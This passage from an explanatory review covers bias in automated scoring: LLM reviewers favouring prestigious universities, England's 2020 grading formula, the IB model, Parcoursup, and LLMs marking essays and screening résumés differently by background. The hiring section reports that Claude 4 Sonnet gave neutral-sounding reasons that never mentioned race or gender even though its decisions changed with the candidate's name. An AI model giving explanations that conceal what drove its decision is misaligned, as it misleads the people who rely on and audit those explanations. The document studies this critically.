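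Howell and colleagues show that changing the university named on identical text changed the model's score, but not that ignoring the university would make scores more accurate. They respond to the accuracy defence by arguing that affiliation may be informative in real life, but that any penalty in their experiment was bias. Because the text was identical, they say, the university's name carried no information about the work. But the model had no information that the universities were assigned at random. If affiliation normally indicates something a reader can't check, such as how carefully a laboratory works, a scorer that used it sensibly would show the same penalty in this experiment.

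Their second experiment is better evidence against the defence. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. A scorer can't become more accurate by relying on false assumptions about universities.

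In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Half the papers had been accepted and half rejected. Each model reviewed every paper under the names of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, and all nine favoured the highly ranked group. When GPT-4o mini reviewed accepted papers, the highly ranked university got the higher rating in 15.3% of comparisons, the lower-ranked one did in 6.2%, and the rest were ties.

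For seven of the models, the researchers also examined the probabilities a model assigns to every possible rating before it prints one. The "hard" rating is the most probable whole number, and the "soft" rating is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B's hard ratings looked nearly neutral, favouring the highly ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%. Its soft ratings favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%.

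Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as a hidden bias that training may have masked but not removed. The preference is real, but the percentages don't measure its size. Suppose a model will rate a paper either 6 or 7, with a 30% chance of a 7 under one university and a 32% chance under another. The soft ratings are 6.30 and 6.32, so the second university comes out ahead by 0.02 points, although the model prints a 6 both times. Rounding therefore explains some of the gap between hard and soft ratings, and that part would appear even if nobody had trained the model to seem neutral.

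Such small differences matter if a system samples its ratings at random, averages many runs or ranks papers by soft score. They can also matter near a cut-off. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they were attributed to highly ranked universities, and 17.5% when they were attributed to lower-ranked ones. The university explains only that difference of about 4 percentage points, and most of the reversals were unrelated to it.

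Some of the written reviews showed that the models had considered the authors' affiliations. In one review, Gemini listed the University of Lagos among its minor concerns because the affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Another model called a Carnegie Mellon affiliation a good sign.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 a government-approved formula openly used each pupil's school to calculate grades across England. The country had cancelled its summer exams because of COVID-19, and Ofqual needed another way to award A levels (taken at about 18) and GCSEs (at about 16). Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got and ranked the pupils within each grade. A statistical model then predicted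 how many of each grade the school should receive.

The model started from the school's past results in the subject and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. For any grade, the predicted share of pupils was

*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade, *q* is the share that this year's pupils would be expected to get given their earlier exam results, *p* is the same expectation for the past pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record.

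Take a school with 20 pupils in A-level chemistry, all with earlier results on record. In previous years 10% got an A and nobody got an A*, the top grade. This year's group is somewhat stronger, with 15% expected to get an A compared with 10% of their predecessors, but no difference at A*. The predicted share of As is

10 + 1 × (15 − 10) = 15%

or three pupils. The predicted share of A*s is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0. The model then goes down the teachers' ranking. The first three pupils get an A and the fourth gets a B, whatever grades their teachers had submitted. (A further step, which this example leaves out, kept national results in line with earlier years.)

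Even if the top-ranked pupil was the best chemist in the school's history, she would still get an A rather than an A*. Her own work affected only her place in the ranking, and her earlier exam results counted only as one-twentieth of a group average. At a school where 10% of pupils usually got an A*, the top two would have got one. Ofqual normally forbids examiners to consider a pupil's school, but here there were no scripts to mark, and grades were based largely on the school's record instead.

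Ofqual decided against simply using the teachers' grades because they would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Some schools had also graded more generously than others, so accepting their grades would have rewarded pupils for having optimistic teachers. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting grades, so the model kept the teachers' rankings and replaced their grades.

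When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a pupil can lose a university place over one grade, and overall figures like these are a poor guide to how the model treated those most at risk, who were exceptional pupils at schools with weak records. If a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting current and past entries together, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, which tended to be too high. This helped schools with small classes, many of them private.

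Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias between social groups. Its *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments to teachers' grades were similar for richer and poorer pupils, though somewhat larger for richer pupils at A and A* and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. This doesn't answer the complaint of the chemist in the example, since a formula can treat two groups equally on average and still give one person the wrong grade because of where she went to school.

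On 17 August, four days after the calculated A-level grades were issued, the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) states that pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher.

### The International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a diploma taught in many countries, also cancelled its 2020 exams. It instead assigned grades with a model that combined a student's coursework, the teachers' predicted grades and a factor called "school context", which was the same for all students taking the same subject at the same school. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* says this factor drew on the school's past predictions and coursework results, and that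 it penalised exceptional students at schools with poor records. The IB replied that average scores were in line with earlier years, and declined to publish the model.

On 8 August 2020, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, issued a draft decision ordering the International Baccalaureate to redo grades that depended on school context and historical data, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that also applies in Norway and requires organisations to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate. A grade is personal data and is supposed to describe the academic level of the student who receives it, but school context and historical data describe other students. The authority therefore considered the grades unfair and inaccurate.

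The strength of this argument depends on what the school factor was for. If a school's teachers have always predicted one grade too high, subtracting a grade corrects a faulty measurement, much as an exam board adjusts the marks of a lenient examiner. Lowering a student's grade because earlier students did badly is harder to defend. The IB's factor apparently did both, and because the model was secret, students couldn't tell which had affected them. Even correcting for teachers' exaggeration can be wrong for an individual, since a teacher who usually exaggerates may be right about one outstanding student.

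The IB then adjusted its results and promised not to lower anyone's grade. Soon afterwards, the law firm Mishcon de Reya raised the possibility that the case could go to the UK regulator, in *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020).

### Parcoursup

School-leavers in France apply to university through Parcoursup, a national platform that opened in 2018. A committee for each course, not the platform, ranks the applicants. Many committees begin with software that combines each applicant's marks using weights the committee has chosen. Since some schools mark more strictly than others, a committee may want to adjust for the applicant's school.

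France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints, concluded in a January 2019 decision that favouring some applicants over others because of where their school is located could amount to discrimination if it led to applicants being excluded on that basis. French law has prohibited discrimination by place of residence since 2014, and most pupils attend a school near home. The Defender also recommended publishing how admissions committees assess applications, including any algorithms they use. The decision doesn't rule out every use of an applicant's school. A committee that corrected for strict marking wherever it occurred would have a better defence than one that preferred central Paris to its suburbs, though the two might produce similar rankings in practice.

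An LLM making admissions decisions might react much less to an applicant's school than to other signs of background. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small open models decide on 30,000 invented applicants to 60 American colleges. One model rejected nearly everyone. For the other three, attending a public rather than a private high school multiplied the odds of admission by 0.82 to 0.97, after adjusting for academic performance and other background details. At most, that would lower a 50% chance of admission to 45%. Being the first in the family to go to college multiplied the odds by 1.9 to 10.3, which would raise a 50% chance to between 65% and 91%.

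When the researchers asked for a short justification with each decision, the public-school penalty grew in two of the three models, and the model that had rejected nearly everyone slightly favoured public schools. The applications gave the type of school but not its name, so the experiment did not test the Defender's concern about a preference for particular schools or districts.

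## Essay marking and the student's background

A teacher or school system may tell an essay-scoring model about a student's background, or the model may infer some of it from the writing. The evidence is clearest for stated background, whose effect a paired test can isolate.

### Descriptions attached to identical writing

In 2023 the education researcher Melissa Warr and two colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) mark identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student. According to Mishra's *BAIS* (2023), another education researcher's summary of the work, students described as Black and as white got similar scores. But students described as poor, or as attending a public school, scored significantly lower than those described as affluent and attending elite private schools.

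Warr and her colleagues call this implicit racial bias, because income and school type correlate with race in the United States. But the test directly shows an effect of class. Adding race to the description would help separate the effects of race and class. If the model marked poor students down only because it associated poverty with being Black, stating that a poor student was white should remove the penalty.

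A later experiment reduced the description of the student to one word. For *GenAI is Racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) wrote a short essay in which an imaginary seventh-grader describes getting ready to study by walking around listening to either rap or classical music. Five models marked each version 50 times. All five gave the classical version a higher average, by 0.1 to 2.2 points out of 100, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 1.7 points was statistically significant. If the music made no difference, all five models would still favor the same version about one time in 16.

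Claude Opus gave the two versions nearly equal marks, but its feedback to the student who listened to classical music was almost a full school grade harder to read (9.2 against 8.3). In Mishra and colleagues' table, Gemini's feedback was slightly simpler for the classical listener, although they write that every model's feedback followed the same pattern as Claude Opus's.

The title is far broader than one essay can support, even after 100 runs per model. The essay is also about study habits, so a marker might think classical music is better preparation for homework, whoever the student is. A stronger test would mention the music in passing, in many essays on unrelated topics.

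### 652 samples with and without a profile

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, presented at a conference in March 2026, used writing from 652 people aged 13 to 16 who had answered questions about personal growth in a mental-health trial. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 marked each sample out of 100 on its own, with a profile of the student, with a rubric, and with both. The profile included details such as the student's race, gender identity and sexual orientation, plus an invented income level and religion.

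Adding the profile raised marks by 2.2 points on average, and adding the rubric lowered them by 3.0. Adding both left marks roughly unchanged. The researchers suggest that newer models inflate the marks of marginalised students to appear fair.

Their breakdown by group doesn't fit this well. White students gained 1.7 points, about as much as Hispanic students, while the marks of Black and Asian students did not change significantly. Since 79% of the sample were gay, lesbian, bisexual or queer, the white students' gain might have come from another line of the profile. The experiment added all the lines at once, so their effects can't be separated. It also compared a profile only with no profile, so it doesn't show whether a Black student and a white student would get different marks for the same text.

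A companion paper, *Feedback or Filtering?*, added Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and examined the reasons the models gave for their marks. Marks again rose when the models received a profile, most of all with Gemini. Coders sorted the reasons by theme without knowing which ones came with a profile. The models mostly praised or criticised emotional insight when they had no profile, and wrote more about grammar, structure and clarity when they had one. In one case, a model treated a reference to fan fiction as playful when the student was anonymous, but as off-topic when the profile gave the student's race and religion.

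The individual cases are weak evidence, because an LLM may give different reasons on two runs of the same prompt. The overall change of criteria is more convincing, and more worrying for a teacher, since a student's identity shouldn't alter what counts as good writing. The models had no rubric in these runs, so they could choose their own criteria. A rubric would probably limit the change, but in the first paper, adding a profile to the rubric lowered the correlation between the two models' marks from 0.76 to 0.38.

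### Written feedback

Students may learn more from comments than from marks, and a description of the student appears to affect comments more than marks. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) comment as an English teacher would on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

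When the sentence described the student as an English learner, the comments contained more words like "spelling", "verb" and "tense" and fewer like "evidence" and "counterargument". Comments for Hispanic students shifted in a similar direction, as if the label implied weak English, and also mentioned family and culture. GPT-4o told one student described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". The words "love" and "wonderful" appeared more often in comments for girls, while boys received more requests for examples and detail.

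To measure these shifts, the researchers picked the 20 words that most distinguished each label's feedback and counted what share of the feedback those words made up. The share rose from 4.9% without the label to 8.7% with it for English learners, from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students, and only from 6.1% to 6.7% for girls. Describing the student as white also raised the share of the words picked for Black students, from 1.0% to 1.4%, so mentioning any race seems to prompt some talk about identity. Some increase was guaranteed because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them, so the percentages are best read as descriptions of the shift.

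One could defend some of this for the label "English language learner", but there is no comparable defence for the racial labels. The prompt asked for comments that would best address the student's needs, and a teacher who enters "English language learner" presumably wants the model to use the information. But each essay received every label, regardless of who wrote it, so the models were responding to a presumed weakness as well as to the mistakes on the page. The extra grammar advice also displaced comments on the argument, which English learners need as much as other students do.

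Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels, so for feedback, a pupil's name in the essay header is probably less of a problem than a line from the pupil's record.

### Background that a model can infer

In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024), who work at the testing company Cambium Assessment, examined the internals of a trained essay-scoring model for information about the pupil's background. They trained XLNet, an older language model, to predict the human marks in PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 American school essays that Tan and colleagues also used. The model agreed with those marks at 0.86 on quadratic weighted kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large disagreements count for more. Agreement between two human markers was 0.75.

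XLNet turns each essay into a list of numbers and calculates the mark from that list. Kwako and Ormerod froze the part that produces the numbers and trained a new final step to predict the pupil's gender, race, disability, family income or status as an English learner. The predictions were poor for every essay question except one about distance learning, where they were accurate for English learners (a kappa of 0.75).

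Being able to predict a pupil's group from the scorer's numbers doesn't show that the scorer uses the group. English learners tend to get lower marks, so numbers that capture the quality of an essay will also help to identify them. Kwako and Ormerod accept that they can't tell whether the information affects the marks. The gaps in marks were small. Among pupils with the same human mark, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations above boys, and Black pupils 0.07 below white pupils.

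In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) at Monash University in Australia made three separate requests to GPT-4o for each essay. They asked it to guess the writer's gender, to guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and to mark the essay. The essays also came from the PERSUADE collection, but the test included only 5,592 of them. Non-native speakers wrote 561 of these, and two-thirds of those 561 were on the distance-learning question.

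GPT-4o declined to guess the writer's gender for about 92% of the essays. It nearly always guessed the writer's language background, and was right 82% of the time, averaged over the six questions. Native speakers wrote 90% of the essays, and on five of the six questions, answering "native" every time would have been right more often than GPT-4o was. GPT-4o must therefore have taken many native writers for non-native ones.

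When GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker, its marks for non-native writers were on average 0.21 points further from the human marks than its marks for native writers, on a six-point scale. When the guess was wrong or uncertain, its marks for non-native writers were 0.04 points closer. Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring errors for non-native writers increase when the model correctly identifies them.

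### Why the guess may not cause the error

When GPT-4o correctly guesses whether a writer is native, the essay looks native if the writer is native and non-native if the writer is not. The paper's regression results therefore don't necessarily show that GPT-4o recognises foreign writers and then marks their essays unfairly. The table groups these results by what GPT-4o guessed, which makes the pattern clearer. It shows the average error in each case, with the few uncertain answers counted as wrong guesses.

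| | GPT-4o guessed native | GPT-4o guessed non-native |
|---|---|---|
| **Native writer** | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| **Non-native writer** | 0.37 | 0.71 |

(Some of the averages for single questions are negative, so these figures reflect the direction of the errors as well as their size.)

For both native and non-native writers, the error was higher when GPT-4o classified the essay as non-native. The classification may have affected the mark. Alternatively, features of the text, such as missing articles or unusual phrasing, may have led separately to the classification and to a mark that differed from the human one.

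GPT-4o also marked the essays and made its guesses in separate sessions, so there is no evidence that it made any guess while marking. To find out whether a belief about the writer affects the mark, researchers would have to keep the essay fixed and change only the belief, for instance by stating in one version that a non-native writer is a native speaker.

### Uneven marks without any stated background

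*Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024) is by Johnson and Zhang of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). According to FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*, they had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, giving it the human markers' scoring guide but no marked examples. They gave it no information about the pupils' race.

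It gave an average of 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from the human markers. It marked White, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower than the human markers did, and Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower (3.2 against 4.3).

The extra loss may have little to do with being Asian American. GPT-4o rarely gave high marks, awarding three 6s where the human markers had awarded 732, and this would lower Asian American pupils' scores the most because they had the highest human marks. Their average was 0.6 points above the overall average under the human markers and 0.4 above it under GPT-4o. A scorer that applied the same rule to every pupil, adding only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from the human markers, would produce this gap. The averages fit that explanation but can't confirm it.

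Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, got more even results from GPT-4o. They gave it a sample essay for each mark and told it how common each mark was. On about 5,200 essays, the differences from the human marks were small for every group and not significant for Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. GPT-4o still gave no 6s. The essays and prompt differed from those at ETS, so the sample essays may not be the reason for the more even results, but a teacher can easily add them.

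### What a gap from human marks can mean

A gap between a model's marks and human marks may come from the essays themselves. If one group writes longer essays, and the model rewards length more than human markers do, that group will gain even though the model's marks don't depend on who the pupils are.

Apparent bias in a model may also come from the human markers. If they forgive small grammatical slips by second-language writers because the meaning is clear, a model that applied the rubric literally would look biased against those writers. Human markers can also be too harsh on a group, which would make a fair model look too generous. Kwako and Ormerod point out that XLNet could be fairer than the human markers even though its gaps between groups were larger than theirs.

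A researcher can attribute the gap to a fault in the model only after ruling out these explanations. Researchers usually try to do this by comparing pupils who got the same human mark, but this can mislead too. Human marks contain some error, so Kelley's formula, from the discussion of schools, also applies here. If two pupils have the same mark, the one from the higher-scoring group probably wrote a slightly better essay, at least if the markers treat the groups alike. An accurate scorer would therefore give that pupil a slightly higher mark on average. The gaps in XLNet's marks are in this direction, since girls and white pupils also had higher human marks.

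Comparing raw averages, as in the ETS figures, tends to err in the opposite direction when a scorer bunches its marks in the middle. The same scorer can therefore look biased against a high-scoring group on one measure and in favour of it on the other.

### First language and the TOEFL essays

Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (July 2026) is the largest of these studies to focus on first language. Gayed trained Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 480 marked essays, then used it to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL tests in 2006 and 2007. The essays came from speakers of eleven first languages, with 1,100 essays per language. The public collection doesn't include the human markers' original scores, only whether those scores put each essay in a low, medium or high band.

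The model put 78% of the essays in the right band, but within each band it gave speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian between 0.21 and 0.33 points more, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This affected which band the essays ended up in. The model moved up 52% of the European-language group's essays that human markers had rated low, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. It moved down 48% of the Japanese speakers' essays that human markers had rated high, compared with 14% of the German speakers'.

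Gayed found no sign that language groups with more essays in the training data did better. Korean and Spanish speakers had contributed nearly the same number, 56 and 52, but the model marked Korean speakers relatively low and Spanish speakers relatively high.

That leaves two explanations. The model may react to features of a writer's first language in a way the rubric doesn't justify, or the bands may be too coarse. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, so if German speakers in it mostly deserved a 5 and Japanese speakers mostly a 4, an accurate model would give the German speakers higher marks on average. The table shows each group's share of high-band essays, as rated by human markers, and how far the model marked the group above or below the average for its band, in standard deviations.

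| First language | Rated high by human markers | Model's marks relative to band average |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 29% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The two columns follow almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Hindi speakers, whom the human markers rated high nearly as often as German speakers, did well within their bands, while Italian speakers had no advantage despite being European. The advantage the model gives a group thus follows the group's average proficiency more closely than its region, as the coarse-band explanation predicts. Coarse bands are therefore the likelier source of most of the gap, but bias remains possible because groups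 with lower average proficiency will also tend to show more traces of their first language. The original marks, in half-point steps, would do much to settle the question.

### Changing only the style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of human marks by comparing versions of the same answer. They answered 20 essay questions in standard academic English, then rewrote each answer three ways: with grammatical errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version out of 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

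Both models penalised them anyway. Informal language lowered scores the most, by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, followed by non-native phrasing (1.35 and 0.90) and grammatical errors (0.60 and 0.30). The same kinds of rewriting lowered scores little or not at all for answers to mathematics and programming questions, presumably because the model could check whether the answer was right.

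The paper reports an effect of 4.25 standard deviations for informal language with Llama. This figure is the average loss divided by how much the loss varied between essays, so it is high mainly because nearly every essay lost about two points. The researchers also wrote all the essays, and turning a formal argument into slang can make it vaguer as well as less formal. Real second-language writing is more varied, and the penalties for it may be smaller. The experiment is still good evidence that these models took off points for phrasing despite instructions not to, but it did not test whether they inferred anything about the writer.

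### Earlier scoring engines

Essay marking was uneven across groups of students before LLMs, and it has not always disadvantaged the same groups. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) traces automated marking back to Project Essay Grade (PEG), which in 1966 predicted marks from surface features such as word counts and sentence length. Later engines, including ETS's e-rater, added measures of grammar, usage and organisation.

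FutureEd cites a 2012 study in which e-rater gave higher marks than human markers did to TOEFL essays by students from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which e-rater scored highly but human markers recognised as off-topic. If so, the cause was a style of exam preparation common in certain countries. A scorer from a 2021 competition, based on the language model BERT, also gave Asian American pupils higher marks than human markers did for answers about a reading passage. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern at ETS, so a school that replaces its scoring engine can't assume that the old audit still applies.

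PEG is still in use and now combines more than 800 features with deep learning. Huang and Wilson compared it with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 541 essays by third- and fourth-graders. On a scale from 6 to 30, PEG's errors were 0.69 points larger for English learners than for other pupils, while the LLMs showed no significant difference. Yet PEG agreed with the human marks more closely than any of the LLMs, even for English learners (a kappa of 0.69, against 0.67 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for Claude and 0.54 for Gemini). The LLMs' errors differed less between the two groups partly because the LLMs marked other pupils' essays less accurately than PEG did.

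### What schools and universities send to the model

Little is known about whether the marking tools now in use pass students' details to the model. Sparks (2026) reports in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* that Tan and colleagues tested models commonly used in classroom products such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI. But Phalen told Sparks that researchers don't know what student information such products can access once a school connects them to its other systems. A learning-management system, which a school uses to set and collect work, may hold students' background characteristics as well as their essays.

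Public accounts of the larger scoring systems are only slightly more informative. The accounts of the Texas test engine and Virginia Tech's admissions reader don't mention personal records, but they describe how developers built the scorers and may not list everything the scorers receive today. The supplier of any of these systems could show whether the model receives personal records by publishing the complete text sent to it with each essay.

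Teachers who write their own prompts can control what student information the model receives. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that as a rule she leaves out context about individual students and gives the model her rubric and a specific goal. She might write that a student usually produces one to three sentences and should be working towards four or five. The model can use this to tailor its comments without information about the student's race, first language or diagnosis.

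## Hiding the detail, telling the model to ignore it, and removing it inside the model

An employer or school that doesn't want a background detail to affect scores can hide it from the model, tell the model to ignore it, edit the model so that the detail has less influence, or have a person check the results. Researchers have tested all four remedies, mostly on job applications.

### Redaction

Redaction means deleting or replacing identifying details before the scorer receives the document. A parser can do this field by field, as Eightfold's does. A separate model can also find each name in the text and replace it with a placeholder.

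*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested the placeholder method on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared once under each of twelve men's names and twelve women's names, and five models scored each version from 1 to 10. Versions with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open model that finds personal details in text, replaced every name with the same placeholder, this gap almost disappeared.

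The design guaranteed that result, because without the names the male and female versions were the same text and any remaining difference had to be noise. Identical requests got different scores 17% of the time, even at temperature zero. The experiment is more useful as evidence that hiding names does little harm, because average scores barely moved. It can't show how well redaction works on résumés that contain other clues to gender.

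GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, which Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute to its safety filter. An employer whose system treated a refusal as a rejection would have turned away many applicants without assessing them. A different placeholder might avoid the refusals, but the researchers tested only one.

Real applications contain many clues to an applicant's background besides the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, differing only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. One version might mention Mandarin and Hokkien, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. From these details alone, LLMs identified the intended ethnicity with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.925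 to 0.997, and the intended gender with scores from 0.911 to 0.980.

The details also affected results. Eighteen models compared each version with a copy that lacked the whole section, and could declare a tie. The win rates of the most and least successful of the eight groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually had the highest win rate, and Indian and Malay applicants were near the bottom. The models agreed on the order of the groups far more than chance would explain, which matters because chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups.

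The researchers removed the four kinds of detail one by one, always leaving languages until last. A model identified ethnicity almost perfectly until they removed the languages, and then its score fell to 0.13. Languages may have been the main clue, but the test can't show what hobbies and activities would have revealed on their own.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés. Every version listed English as the only language, and only the text about community work, activities and interests suggested a background (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese). The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. Deleting names and languages therefore isn't enough to hide an applicant's background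 from a model.

As with the essay scorer XLNet, a model that can identify someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés against a job description, minority applicants' scores were within 0.13 points of Anglo applicants' on a 100-point scale. This small gap is reassuring, but most of the models shortlisted everyone, so we can learn little from the experiment about applicants near a cut-off.

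The Singapore results look worse partly because those résumés also differed in languages. When the stated language was the only difference, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested. None of the advertisements required a language, so Tan and colleagues treat languages as irrelevant to the jobs. An employer in Singapore might reasonably disagree, since Mandarin could help with customers. Some hobbies may be relevant too, and the researchers accept that "Robotics Club" may indicate an applicant's technical interests as well as their gender.

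Deleting everything that hints at background would therefore remove some useful information. It could also put some applicants at a disadvantage if the software deleted more from their applications than from others. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between a résumé with the extra section and the same résumé without it, the models chose the fuller one about 59% to 65% of the time. Deleting the section from every application would remove that disadvantage, but the employer would still lose whatever the section showed about the applicants' skills.

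### Telling the model to ignore it

Early tests of anti-bias instructions were encouraging. In 2023 experiments on Claude 2, Tamkin and colleagues found that simply asking the model not to let demographic details influence its decision greatly reduced the gaps between groups. Another team reported similar success with real résumés.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether these instructions still worked when the prompt looked more like an employer's. Karvonen and Marks changed the name and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology workers to suggest a Black or white man or woman, then asked the model whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring, and most published results are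 averages over the four.

With a simple prompt, the instructions appeared to work, and all four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

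The gap disappeared when the researchers asked these three commercial models to give a sentence or two of reasoning first. It returned when they also told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. For this test the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points, or 15 with particular instructions. They always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found in most models released since 2024.

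The gaps were about the same size without the passages from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir.

The simple test may have been poor at detecting bias. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in it, so few candidates were close to rejection. In the realistic setting, the models accepted 40% to 83%. A preference strong enough to raise a 40% chance of an interview to 50% would raise a 95% chance only to about 97%. Some of the bias that seemed to return in the realistic setting may therefore have been present in the simple test, in which case the instructions never worked as well as the early tests suggested. Either way, the realistic result is the relevant one for an employer with many applicants per vacancy.

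The prompts were still simpler than a real employer's because they had no detailed job description, and all the résumés came from one field. The study covered only Black and white candidates and two genders, so it doesn't show whether an instruction would stop a model from using an applicant's age or nationality.

### Colleges and neutral-sounding reasons

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether a college could have the same effect as a name. They removed the names and added a line to each résumé saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and have mostly white students. When given Meta's details, the open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, despite the anti-bias instructions.

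Prestige is unlikely to explain this, since Georgetown and Emory are generally harder to get into. The researchers' best evidence that race was responsible is that an edit to the models, described below, reduced the gap even though it was based on racial differences in entirely different texts.

In the conditions with significant gaps, the researchers searched the models' stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out longer reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of them.

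In one pair, both candidates had the same military IT career. The model accepted Tamika Williams because her skills were "transferable" from government work. It rejected Todd Baker, citing the same government background, an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only that one. Some of the 63 flips may have been random, in which case the model left no hidden influence out of its explanation, but randomness can't explain a 10-point gap in one direction.

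### Later tests of instructions

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested an instruction as well as redaction, on models that included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women's advantage was 0.14 points with the instruction and 0.16 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error is wide enough that the instruction could have reduced the advantage by about 40%, and the researchers tried only one wording. Similarly, in the essay experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, models penalised informal style even when told not to.

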